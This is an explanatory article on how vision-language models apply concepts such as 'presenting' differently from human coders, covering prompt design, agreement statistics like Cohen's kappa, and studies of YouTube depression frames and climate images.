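# How pretrained multimodal models' category expectations differ from human use of concepts in unfamiliar styles and settings

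## Concepts, pretrained models and how their disagreement is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images and text together and can then label a picture, describe it or answer questions about it. Social scientists have started to use such models for work that people used to do by hand, such as sorting thousands of images into categories, and psychologists compare the models with people. Both groups need to know whether a model applies a word like "presenting" or "crab" to the same things people do. It mostly does on ordinary photographs, but it is less reliable on quick sketches, memes and casually filmed videos, and the size of that difference has to be measured carefully.

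*Can Large Language Models Grasp Concepts in Visual Content?* (Liu, Su and Seth, 2025) describes a frame from a YouTube short about depression in which a person gestures at a caption, "5th grade: Hey kid listen up". The study's human coders (people who label material by a fixed scheme) called this presenting, because the hand presents the scene in the caption to the viewer. When asked without a definition of presenting, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a small open model from early 2024, answered no. Its stated reasons were that the picture showed no speaker at a podium or lectern, and no slide or graphic. It answered yes when a definition was added.

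So the model could probably make out the hand well enough. The trouble lay in what it took a presentation to be. A concept, in this line of research, is whatever a person or a model uses to decide whether a word applies to something. A pretrained model's category expectation is the set of features that it treats as typical or necessary for a concept before anyone gives it a definition or examples, and for this model and this word the set seems to have included a lectern. (Only "seems", because a model's stated reasons need not describe how it arrived at its answer.)

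### How people use concepts

The human judgments in this comparison vary between people and with the setting. In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments in which he showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. People agreed on the typical cups and bowls but, as *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) summarises the result, disagreed a good deal on drawings that fell in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Course notes from the University of Illinois add that the balance between the two names shifted gradually as Labov changed the vessel's proportions. According to the notes, people were also more likely to call the same drawing a bowl when they imagined it holding food, such as rice, and more likely to call a doubtful shape a vase when they imagined it holding flowers.

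Labov tried to define "cup" formally. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* quotes the start of his definition, in which "cup" denotes round containers with a ratio of depth to width of 1 ± r. Because r is a margin, even this formal definition gives no single shape at which a container stops being a cup.

One person's category judgments can also vary over time. *Finding Fuzziness* reports an experiment in which people judged whether items belonged to categories such as fruit, then judged them again a few weeks later. They often contradicted their earlier answers on borderline items like the tomato. Children apparently have to learn that categories can lack sharp boundaries. *Cups and glasses* (2008), a study of when they learn this, started from the hypothesis that young children separate cups from other things by one or two perceptual features and only later learn that the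 boundary is often vague.

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied sets that people put together for a purpose, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket all belong to that set but share almost no visible features. Barsalou asked whether such sets have the graded structure that psychologists had already found in everyday categories. In a category with graded structure, some members are better examples than others (a chair is better furniture than a bookcase), the membership of some things is uncertain (is a radio furniture?), and non-members differ in how far outside the category they lie.

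In Barsalou's first experiment, twelve students read a short story about somebody with a goal, then circled which of six items belonged to a category and ranked all six from best example to worst. One category was ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. Its items included moving to the mountains of South America under a new identity, staying in Las Vegas and, as a deliberately doubtful case, moving to Reno. Barsalou scored agreement on each item from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). Five of the eight doubtful items averaged .17, roughly a seven-to-five split among the twelve students. The other items in the same sets averaged .96.

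Students agreed on the order of the items, however, about as well in sets with doubtful cases (.92) as in sets without them (.88). Barsalou concluded that people may agree on how to order things from better to worse examples of a category and still be unsure where the category ends. This matters for any comparison with a model because yes-or-no labels record only where someone set that boundary, not how they ordered the items.

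People agree only moderately about typicality, even for common categories such as fruit and tools. When Barsalou had another twelve students rate examples on a seven-point scale, one student's ratings correlated with another's at .50 on average for common categories and .56 for ad hoc ones.

His last experiment bears most directly on the gesture and the caption. Students saw four items and had to name the category they formed. Half of them first read a story that supplied a goal, and the other half saw only the items. Agreement on the ad hoc categories was .90 with the story, or slightly more than two different ideas among twelve answers, and .59 without it, or nearly six. The story gave no such help with fruit, birds and sports, since students could recognize apple, orange, banana and peach as fruit without it. A model that gets one frame and a bare question is in roughly the position of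 the students without the story. The researchers who coded the YouTube frames, by contrast, had picked the concept themselves and knew what they wanted it for.

Later work offers a reason for the difference between fruit and things to save in a fire. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, typicality in everyday categories depends largely on family resemblance, meaning how many features a member shares with the other members. In ad hoc categories, it depends on how close a member is to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the goal. The ideal food to eat on a diet has zero calories, though few foods do. Ideals also matter in everyday categories. For example, people judge how typical a vegetable is partly by how nutritious it is.

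Some researchers call all concepts ad hoc, arguing that nobody represents a category the same way twice. The encyclopedia entry instead distinguishes categories that cut across the way features cluster in the world from the ordinary flexibility of every concept. "Presenting" looks like a case of ordinary flexibility, in which a familiar word is applied in a new setting, though its uses there share a purpose (showing somebody something) more than an appearance. People can also agree on a use for the length of a conversation, as when two partners settle on a name for an odd shape, which psychologists call a conceptual pact.

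### How a model acquires its expectations

A VLM's visual expectations begin with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and whose image network many later models reuse, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training takes a batch of N images together with the captions that accompanied them on the web and computes a similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j. Of the N × N pairings only N are real. The training procedure then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the real pairs relative to the false ones, and for this reason engineers call it contrastive. For image i the quantity to reduce is

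loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same from captions to images.

Training strengthens whatever features of a picture help to pick its own caption out of the batch, without anyone supplying a definition of a presentation. If most web pictures with "presentation" in the caption contain a screen and a lectern, then those objects help identify the caption better than a hand pointing at overlaid text does. To label a new picture, a researcher writes candidate captions ("a photo of a crab", "a photo of a spider") and takes the one with the highest similarity to the picture. Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Codebooks to VLMs* that this method appeals to social scientists because it works on new kinds of image without further training, and labelled training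 data are scarce and expensive in their field.

CLIP can only match images with text, so models that answer questions add a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. In the LLaVA family, which includes the model in the opening example, a small connecting network converts the output of a CLIP image network into a form the language model can take as input. After training first on captions and then on questions and answers about images, the combined model can reply in sentences. Its expectations therefore come from both the pictures that usually go with a word and what people usually write about it.

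Together with Barsalou's results, this gives some reason to expect trouble with ad hoc categories, because contrastive training picks up features that occur together, and members of ad hoc categories, unlike those of everyday ones, don't share such features. But the language model was trained on plenty of text about fires and suitcases, and could list what to save or pack without training on images of the objects side by side. A one-sentence definition also changed the model's answer about the gesture, so the model already had, in some form, what it needed for the broader use of "presenting". Liu and colleagues did not trace the podium back to particular training examples, so the explanation from training data is a plausible inference that nobody has checked for this frame.

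Adding that sentence of definition was prompt engineering, which means changing a model's instructions, definitions or examples without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). A researcher might add to the prompt a codebook, the written list of categories with definitions and examples that human coders use, or demonstrations, which are labelled examples. In either case, someone has to turn an abstract concept into instructions for deciding what counts as an instance, a step social scientists call operationalisation. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, targeted dataset, so it affects every later answer, including answers to questions the new data did not cover.

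If a better prompt removes a mismatch, the model could already apply the concept and merely had a different default. Success with fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something new or may only have changed its default. A failed prompt is weak evidence that the model can't apply the concept, since another wording might have worked. Prasse and colleagues note that models can classify the same image differently when only the phrasing of the question changes, so they ran several paraphrases of each prompt and reported the mean and the spread.

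### Three questions about a match

When a model and a group of people label the same pictures, agreement between them can mean at least three things: the model gives the right label, it makes mistakes on the same pictures as people do, or, where people give several answers, it spreads its answers across labels as they do. Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) argue in *SEVA*, a benchmark of hand-drawn sketches, that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model understands a drawing in a human-like way. They also compare how varied the answers are and how close in meaning the wrong answers are to the right one.

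The question about right labels hides another, which is who decides. For a sketch there is an outside answer, the word that the person drawing had to draw. For "presenting" there is only what the coders decided. Liu and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for this reason and write of "alignment", meaning consistency with the human labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which model and coders give the same label:

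pₒ = (items with the same label) / (all items)

Raw agreement overstates how well a model matches human coders when a category is rare. If coders label 20 of 100 frames "presenting" and the model labels only 5 that way, 4 of them correctly, the two agree on 83% of the frames even though the model misses 16 of the 20.

| | Coders: presenting | Coders: not presenting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: presenting | 4 | 1 | 5 |
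| Model: not presenting | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 79 = 83 frames, and 83% sounds respectable for a model that missed 16 presenters out of 20. A model that answered "no" to every frame would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two would reach if each kept its own rate of saying yes but handed out the answers at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

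Here pₑ, the chance agreement, is 0.20 × 0.05 for a shared yes plus 0.80 × 0.95 for a shared no, or 0.77. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the model that always says no would get. For more than two coders, or for data with gaps, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

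*A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa between a model-based system and each of two human annotators. In the category for October 7, Hamas and the hostages, raw agreement was 91.8% and 89.9%, and kappa was 0.75 and 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about two-thirds. On whether a creator used hashtags strategically, kappa was 0.55 and 0.65, but the annotators and the system could also answer "unclear". On videos where both the annotator and the system answered yes or no, kappa fell to 0.16 and 0.39, because much of the agreement had been on "unclear".

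One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the category is in the sample. If 50 of the 100 frames had shown presenting, and the model had still found one presenter in five and wrongly flagged one in eighty of the other frames, raw agreement would have dropped to about 59% and kappa to about 0.19. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between collections with different proportions of the category.

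Kappa also doesn't distinguish between two faults that Barsalou's rankings separate. The model in the table gave only five yes answers, which limited its kappa to at most 0.35, so most of its shortfall comes from answering yes so seldom. It may rank the frames from better to worse examples much as the coders do but set its threshold for yes too high, in which case a looser definition in the prompt might recover many of the missing 16. Or it may rank them differently, in which case a looser definition would mostly add false alarms. Asking the model for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers would help distinguish these cases, but it would require collecting ratings from people too.

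Kappa can also measure whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. The researcher first marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the model and the person each get 90 pictures out of 100 right. Their marks would match on 82 pictures by chance. If they share five of their ten mistakes, the marks match on 90 pictures and kappa is about 0.44. If they share none, the marks match on 80 and kappa is about −0.11, although both are still 90% accurate.

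This requires correct answers that don't come from the person being compared. These are easy to get for sketches but harder for "presenting", where one coder would have to be scored against the others. It also requires results for each picture. Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the 16 sketches of each object made under the same time limit before computing their measures, so their figures can show that people and models both struggle with lions drawn in four seconds, but not that they struggle with the same sketches.

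### Spread and the human ceiling

Where people give one picture several names, the single most popular name throws information away. Imagine that twelve people name a hasty sketch and six write crab, three spider and three lobster. The label distribution is then ½, ¼, ¼. Its entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The human answers for the sketch have an entropy of 1.5 bits, while twelve identical answers would have an entropy of 0. A model that answers "crab" every time gets the most popular label right, but its entropy is 0, so it shows none of the human uncertainty. Entropy doesn't depend on which labels were given, so a model that answered "hand" half the time and "tree" and "sun" a quarter of the time each would match the human entropy exactly.

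Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the labels themselves. It takes the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q, forms their average M = ½(P + Q), and asks how much more spread out the average is than the two were on their own:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for distributions with no label in common. The model that always says crab scores 0.31 against the twelve people, and the one that says hand, tree and sun scores 1. Some papers report the square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is a distance in the geometrical sense (going by way of a third distribution is never shorter than going directly). It also makes small differences look larger, turning 0.31 into 0.56, so readers have to check which of the two a table contains. Asking a model the same question many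 times gives a distribution of answers, but a sampling setting controls how varied they are, so part of any match or mismatch with people may come from that setting.

The same formula can compare whole collections instead of single pictures. Prasse and colleagues recommend it for studies of trends, where a researcher wants to know what share of climate images show protests, for example, and can accept errors on individual images as long as they cancel out. The divergence can be low even when the model mislabels many images. For the 100 frames, the divergence between the coders' split of 20 to 80 and the model's split of 5 to 95 is only 0.04. If a model labeled 20 frames as presenting and all 20 were wrong, the divergence would be a perfect 0, but kappa would be −0.25.

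Labelling errors may be acceptable when measuring trends, provided the errors stay steady. There is reason to doubt that errors from category expectations will, because they depend on style, which can change over time. Suppose a model recognises 90% of formal presenters and 20% of informal ones. If informal videos grow from a fifth of all presenting to four-fifths, the share of presenters the model finds drops from 76% to 34%. A chart of its labels would then show presenting in decline, although only the style had changed.

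All of these numbers need something to stand next to, and perfect agreement is the wrong thing, since people don't reach it. The human ceiling is how well people match one another on the same task. For n coders the usual figure is the average over all pairs,

ceiling = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ a(i, j), with i < j

where a(i, j) is the agreement, raw or as kappa, between coders i and j. In *A Multimodal Framework* the two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of thematic judgements, and the system agreed with them on 75.1% and 74.0%. The gap that the system might fairly close is thus about 13 percentage points, and not 25. Spread has a ceiling too. Two groups of twelve people will not produce identical distributions for a sketch, so the divergence between two random halves of the human answers shows how close to 0 a model could reasonably come.

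A study can get the ceiling wrong in a few ways. Many studies compare the model with a majority vote or an agreed label, but use the agreement between pairs of single coders as the ceiling. Because a majority vote or agreed label is steadier than any one coder, a model can pass that ceiling without matching people better than another person would. A fair ceiling is the agreement between one coder and the majority of the others. Selecting which frames to analyze can also shift the ceiling. Liu and colleagues dropped ambiguous frames before their analysis, which is common and sensible when the aim is clean labels, but people disagree on those frames, so removing them makes coders look more unanimous than they are. The ceiling may also be low. *A Multimodal Framework* points out that a system that beats a poor human benchmark has been shown to be no less consistent than a second expert. It is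 still unclear whether the system or the experts measure the concept reliably.

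## "Presenting" in YouTube Shorts about depression

Liu and colleagues wanted to study how the look of a YouTube video in which someone talks about their depression affects the likes and comments it gets. This requires labels for far more frames than a small team can code by hand, so they first tested whether a model could do it. They picked four concepts that seemed likely to matter to viewers. Presenting is a style of address in which the creator delivers information, and interacting is one in which the creator builds a simulated personal relationship with the audience. Diversity is how varied an image is in its colours, composition and ideas, and arousal is how much alertness or excitement it produces.

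### The frames, the coders and the prompts

The researchers searched YouTube for "depression", collected details of 3,892 videos and drew 150 of them at random. A program then pulled out frames that differed enough from one another in structure. After the researchers threw out black, blurry and transitional frames, 725 frames from 142 videos remained, or about five per video. LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B received these one at a time, with no sound, transcript or neighbouring frames. (The researchers had first tried Video-LLaMA, a model that takes in whole clips, on ten videos. It handled the concepts badly and needed a lot of computing power.)

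Two of the researchers coded the same 200 frames, and a third voted where they disagreed. Once agreement passed 75%, the three divided up the rest, so at least 525 of the 725 frames were each coded by only one person. The coders answered yes or no for presenting and interacting, and high or low for diversity and arousal.

The model then got four prompts per concept for every frame, in random order. The table shows shortened versions of the four prompts for presenting, with the model's answers on two frames that the coders had labelled presenting. One is the frame with the gesture at the caption about fifth grade. The other shows a smiling person with a caption over the picture.

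| Prompt | What the model received | Gesture frame | Smile frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Only the question: is this a presenting style, yes or no, and why? | No | Yes |
| Simple | The question and a definition: delivering information, typically with visual aids like slides or graphics | Yes | No |
| Detailed | The same, plus three examples: a businessman with slides, a student giving a speech, a general rallying troops | Yes | No |
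| Open-minded | The same, plus a reminder that these are only examples and that other scenarios may count | Yes | Yes |

### Two frames and one definition

On the gesture frame, the naive prompt brought out the expectation, described earlier, of a podium and slides. Each of the three longer prompts was enough to correct it.

The smile frame showed the opposite pattern. Under the naive prompt, the model classified it as presenting and described the overlaid caption as "a common technique used in presentations". Given the definition, the model rejected the label. Its stated reason was that there was "no visible slide or graphic that would be associated with a presentation". The three examples didn't change this answer, and only the open-minded prompt restored the original one. Liu and colleagues attribute the rejection to the words "slides or graphics" in the definition, which the model apparently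 treated as a requirement. The definition puts "typically" before those words, so a presentation without slides should still have counted.

A definition can replace one overly narrow expectation with another, but this doesn't fully explain the model's answers, because no fixed checklist fits both frames. The model had rejected the gesture frame, citing the absence of slides and graphics, yet it accepted that frame when given a definition that mentions them. And if it always required a lectern or a slide, it should also have rejected the smile frame under the naive prompt.

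Perhaps "delivery of information" widened the concept on one frame while "slides or graphics" narrowed it on the other. Both frames may instead lie so close to the model's dividing line that almost any rewording could flip them, in which case the reasons it gave matter much less. Liu and colleagues wrote only one version of each prompt, and testing several paraphrases, like those Prasse and colleagues used, would help decide between these explanations.

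The examples in the detailed prompt were also an odd choice for YouTube. The businessman, the student and the general all address an audience in a fairly formal setting, whereas most Shorts in the sample were informal and casually filmed. These examples could easily strengthen the expectation that the prompt was supposed to weaken.

The coders counted a hand pointing at a caption as presenting, though the written definition doesn't settle whether a caption is a "graphic" or whether pointing at one delivers information. They were applying a looser rule than the written definition, and the model never received that rule. A model that follows the definition literally can therefore disagree with the coders without having misunderstood it. The obvious next step would have been to state the coders' rule in the prompt, for example that pointing at on-screen text counts, and to test the new prompt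 on frames that weren't used to write it.

### The pattern across the four concepts

No prompt came out best for all four concepts. The model agreed with the coders most on arousal and diversity, and its agreement on presenting and interacting was lower and more variable. The naive prompt already did well for arousal, diversity and interacting. For presenting it did very badly, and this was the only concept for which more guidance brought large gains. Even there the gains did not grow steadily with the amount of detail. (Whether more detail helps in general is a question for the larger study of climate images in the next section.)

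Definitions sometimes made the model's judgments of "interacting" worse. The model first classified the style of one frame as interacting because it was "dynamic and engaging" and invited the viewer to wonder what was going on. With the detailed prompt, the model rejected that label because the image "is a still photograph" and gave no sign of engagement with an audience. The first of these reasons would have ruled out every item in the collection, since all were still images.

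Liu and colleagues explain the difference between the concepts by suggesting that arousal and diversity have surface cues, such as a distressed face or a crowded, colourful picture, while presenting and interacting depend on how the parts of a picture relate to each other. A raised hand might be a greeting to the viewer, which would suggest interacting, and only the caption shows that it is a gesture of presenting. This explanation seems plausible, but problems with how arousal and diversity were scored (below) make the contrast less certain than it appears.

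The model had particular trouble with two kinds of frame. In the first, overlaid text conflicted with the picture. The researchers report that the model usually followed the text, and suggest, without testing it, that this is because it had trained on more text than images. The second kind had no real people in it, and included cartoons, memes and abstract art. The model tended to treat memes as non-interactive because nobody in them was talking to the viewer. It also rejected a hand-drawn picture of self-harm, which might have been a call for help, because the drawing had no conversational language or behaviour. To read the drawing differently, a coder would need to know why people post such pictures. Later sections cover direct tests of how models handle memes and sketches.

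### How much weight the scores can bear

Liu and colleagues published their agreement scores as plotted distributions, without a table of numbers. They produced each distribution by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly drew a new set of annotations at random from the original pool, allowing repeats, and computed the agreement each time. The spread shows how much a score might have changed with a different draw of frames, but not with a different wording or a different coder. It is probably also too narrow, because the method treats frames as independent even though the five or so from one video tend to resemble each other.

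The scores measure consistency with the human labels without correcting for chance agreement as kappa would. This correction can matter when categories are skewed, which is why *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) reports both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Its human annotators agreed 81% of the time on the questions about sound, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.58.

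A smaller study with the same model, *Harnessing LLMs for Automated Video Content Analysis* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports percentages for "presenting". It used 203 frames from 25 videos about depression. Every prompt contained a definition, and the one for presenting also mentioned business presentations, lectures and seminars. Two people coded the frames and resolved their differences, and the study compared the model's answers with the resulting labels.

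| Question about the frame | Two coders with each other | Model with settled label |
|---|---|---|
| Is somebody crying? | 98.5% | 93.1% |
| Is there food or drink? | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| Is somebody giving treatment? | 96.1% | 73.9% |
| How many people are there? | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Is somebody talking? | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| What is the emotional tone? | 79.1% | 32.5% |
| Is the style presenting? | 70.9% | 62.1% |
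| Is the style interacting? | 60.7% | 57.1% |

The researchers concluded that the model was better with concrete things than with abstract ones like emotion and style, and its raw scores support this. But people also found the two styles, presenting and interacting, hard. The model fell about 9 percentage points short of the coders on presenting, the same as on counting people, and only 4 points short on interacting. Its shortfall on emotional tone was much larger, at 47 points.

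These gaps are somewhat too small, because the model was compared with settled labels and the coders only with each other. The 62% may also not be impressive, since a model that always answered no would have matched it if 62% of the frames were not presenting.

The explanations from 2024 fit the later account. When asked about presenting, the model rejected a close-up of a face with a rose and a tear because it looked like digital artwork "rather than a slide from a presentation". It seems to have been checking whether the picture was a slide, even though its definition was about delivering information.

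In the 2025 study, the coders rated arousal and diversity as high or low, but the prompts also let the model answer "moderate", and the paper gives no rule for scoring that answer. This makes it less clear what agreement means for these two concepts than for the others, although they had the best agreement.

The scores also do not separate misses from false alarms. This matters most for the open-minded prompt, which practically encourages the model to say yes. With that prompt, the model got both example frames right, but the correct answer was yes for both. A prompt that only made the model more likely to say yes would also have gotten them right, while causing more false alarms on frames that weren't presenting.

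As for the model's reasons, there are two grounds for caution. In the 2024 study Liu and colleagues had asked for the label and the explanation separately, and on one frame the label was "No" while the explanation began "Yes". They asked for both at once in 2025 to avoid such contradictions. This makes the two match, but it can't show that the explanation describes what produced the answer. (The prompt put the yes or no first and the explanation second, so the model may well have been justifying an answer it had already given.)

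The choice of frames is the other reason for caution. The researchers read the model's explanations only for frames on which its answer changed between prompts. This excluded frames where it gave the same wrong answer under all four prompts, and its expectation could have been strongest in those cases.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning or more elaborate prompts could help the model with unfamiliar genres. They tried neither, because they wanted to know what the model could do without such help. They also didn't show it any labelled frames. A few dozen frames labelled by the coders might have conveyed the looser use of "presenting" better than any definition, but this is a guess.

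### What a still frame leaves out

Some of the disagreement may come from the use of isolated stills. In 2024 the researchers suspected that these also lowered agreement between the human coders, since style and emotion often depend on what happens before and after. Later work has tested how much worse a model performs with stills than with video, though it gave the model more than one still at a time.

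Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, packed 16 frames from each video into a single grid image. For the main results, GPT-4o-mini had to identify which of 18 hashtags the creator had used on each of 900 TikTok videos. It got 71% right from either the frames or the transcript alone, and between 82% and 83% from both together. In a smaller comparison using Google's Gemini, kappa for one grid was within 0.05 of kappa for the full video, with about 15% of the input.

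So still frames can substitute for video fairly well if there are enough of them and the transcript is included, but this depends on the task. When the same researchers asked for a character's sentiment in short clips from the sitcom *Friends*, the transcript alone did best at 61%, followed by frames with the transcript at 59% and frames alone at 44%.

In the broadest test, *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) gave six open models the same videos in up to nine forms, including a transcript, extracted speech and on-screen text, 16 frames with sound, and a video file. They call the issue representation validity, meaning whether the form given to the model keeps the information the concept needs, whether the model uses that information and combines it across channels, and whether the resulting labels support the estimates researchers want to make. For example, nobody can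 tell from a transcript whether a video has music, and a model that receives the soundtrack may still not use it.

They scored the models by macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms within each category and averages over the categories, with 1 as a perfect score. On seven concepts in German-language TikTok news, 16 frames with sound scored within about 0.01 of the video file on average. Going up to 32 frames changed almost nothing, and going down to four lowered scores by at most 0.04. Using stills therefore lost little, but the smallest input they tried was four frames with sound, while LLaVA had one frame and no sound. Removing the sound lowered every model's score for recognising hate by 0.10 to 0.21, while on the news concepts four of the six models lost almost nothing and the other two lost 0.05 and 0.07.

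Two of their categories resemble those in the depression study. "Visual set-up", which covers whether a journalist is visible and what type of footage appears, depends on images. Frames with sound scored 0.36 higher than extracted text on average, and every model improved. For calls to interact, which may be purely visual, frames with sound scored 0.22 to 0.28 higher than text in three models and 0.01 to 0.15 lower in the other three. No single input was best for calls to interact, much as no single prompt was best for Liu and colleagues' four concepts.

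Text and video led to different mistakes, and always picking the right answer of the two would have raised scores by a median of 0.07. But giving the model both in one call brought no median gain over whichever input was better alone. This seems to clash with the large gain on hashtags, but Pipal and colleagues' video input already included the speech, so the extracted text had less to add. Their result is still discouraging for the gesture frame, where the answer depends on relating a hand to a line of text, although that task is somewhat different because both are inside one picture.

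Correcting for chance made the results look worse here too. Of 252 results on the news concepts, only 12% reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, although the highest macro-F1 score was 0.94.

Pipal and colleagues also ran the kind of analysis that the depression researchers had wanted their labels for. With human labels, news videos about conflict got more views. When the models' labels were used instead, the estimated effect of conflict shrank to a fifth of its size on average, and the effect of negative news shrank to about half. Choosing the input with the best macro-F1 helped little. Among three main inputs, it gave the most accurate estimate in 17 of 42 comparisons, compared with the 14 expected from choosing at random.

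Researchers can partly correct for the model's labelling errors by having people label a random sample, using it to estimate how much those errors bias a result, and subtracting that bias from the result for the whole collection. Zhu and Gligorić found that about 100 human labels were enough for stable estimates of how common a category is, while effects like those on views needed at least 200. Liu and colleagues could have made such a correction with their 725 labelled frames, but it would have moved the results towards the coders' looser sense of "presenting", and at least 525 of the frames were each labelled by only one coder.

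### Newer models

LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B is far behind the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four prompts on a current model. In codebook work without video, the best recent models look about as consistent as human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.44 for the agreement of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with six original coders, compared with 0.45 among the coders. Weaker models did not consistently reach this level.

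*A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* is the closest thing to a retest on short videos. It cites the depression study and asks similar questions about style. GPT-5.1 answered yes or no to six of them, such as whether the creator used humour or told a personal story, for 100 TikTok videos. Its average kappa with two experts was 0.40, compared with 0.42 between the experts.

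GPT-5.1 and the experts disagreed more on "educational content", perhaps the closest of the six to presenting, than the average suggests. GPT-5.1 found it in 61% of the videos, while one expert found it in 9% and the other in 22%. LLaVA had applied "presenting" too narrowly in the gesture frame, while GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, applied this category too broadly. The experts barely agreed with each other on this question, with a kappa of 0.18. They also had definitions, examples and a decision rule, while GPT-5.1 was given only a short question to save money, much like LLaVA under the naive prompt. It is untested whether the experts' instructions would have lowered GPT-5.1's 61%.

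This result also provides little evidence about how models interpret images, because GPT-5.1 never received any. It received a transcript and frame descriptions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model from 2025. Without the descriptions, its average kappa stayed at 0.40. Most of the questions concerned what creators said, which a transcript covers well enough. GPT-5.1 would have had information about a silent gesture at a caption only if the smaller model had included it in a description.

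## Climate images and a social science codebook

The depression study used only four concepts and one small model, so it can't show whether longer definitions help in general. In early 2026, Prasse and colleagues compared prompts on a much larger scale, using images from posts on X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned climate change between 2019 and 2022. The models labeled each image on five dimensions: the animals in it, any climate action such as protest or renewable energy, any consequence of climate change, the setting, and the type of image (photo, meme, infographic and so on).

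### The images and the codebook

The smaller of the two collections has 1,038 images labelled by social scientists. Of these, 662 come from *Viral climate imagery* (Bravo, Silva Luna and Walter, 2025), which coded the images in each month's ten most liked and retweeted posts. Prasse's team added 376 more so that every category had at least 21 images. The experts' raw agreement ranged from 89% to 97% across dimensions. Bravo's coders could read the text of a post when its image was ambiguous, but the models were not given that text.

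The larger collection has 1.2 million images. An earlier version, in *Towards Understanding Climate Change Perceptions*, took its labels from hashtags. For the 2026 version, Google's Gemini model described each image, and Meta's Llama 3 turned the description into labels. Three workers from a labelling company looked at each of 50,000 images with the proposed label printed in the corner, and said whether the label was correct. The researchers used only the labels the workers accepted to score the models.

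Vision benchmarks mostly use classes that don't overlap and are about equally specific, whereas the categories in a codebook depend on what the researchers want to find out. Polar bears have their own category here because they are the most popular animal in climate images, while most other wild land animals with fur share "land mammal". A polar bear is also a land mammal, so "land mammal" has to mean "any land mammal without its own category", and a model can only get that meaning from the rest of the list.

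Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, propose partial credit for such cases. A model that answers "conifer" for a Norway spruce is correct but not specific, and they measure correctness and specificity separately. This would be a fairer way to score a model that calls a polar bear a land mammal, though it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to count polar bears.

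The codebook also has "other" and "no" categories, such as "other setting" and "no consequences", which have no typical appearance for a model to learn. Even "polar bear" covers more than actual polar bears. Workers were instructed to count symbolic and artistic depictions and references in text, and the collections include a polar bear costume, a bear made of snow and a screenshot that only mentions polar bears.

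### How well the models did

Prasse and colleagues tested six models that answer written questions and 15 CLIP-like models that match images to captions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, came first on every dimension in both collections. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was at most 8 percentage points behind. Size didn't help much. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini or better, while the 30-billion version did worse because its answers changed a lot between paraphrases of the same prompt.

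The table gives macro accuracy on the larger collection. Macro accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly in each category, averaged over the categories, so a category with 44 images counts as much as one with 45,000.

| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, headline figure | Gemini, from the detailed results | Best CLIP-like model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
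| Climate action | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Consequences | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Type of image | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Setting | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Two of the headline figures don't match the detailed results, and the paper doesn't explain why. The difference affects the conclusion for animals. The headline figure of 0.76 makes them the easiest dimension, which would fit the idea that models are better with objects than with abstract concepts, but the detailed results average 0.67, which puts them behind climate action. Much of the gap comes from the 44 images of mixed animals, only 9% of which the model got right. Without them, the average for animals is 0.73.

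The reported gap between Gemini and the CLIP-like models also needs correcting. For type of image, Prasse and colleagues report 0.20, but the gap is 0.23. For animals and consequences, it shrinks to about 0.07 if the detailed results are right.

Much of the difference between the best CLIP-like model and Gemini on consequences comes from images that show none. The CLIP-like model recognised only 9% of these, compared with 31% for Gemini. With "no consequences" left out, the CLIP-like model scores 0.60 and Gemini 0.64. CLIP-like models are well known to have trouble recognising absence, which makes sense because they are trained on captions, and captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show.

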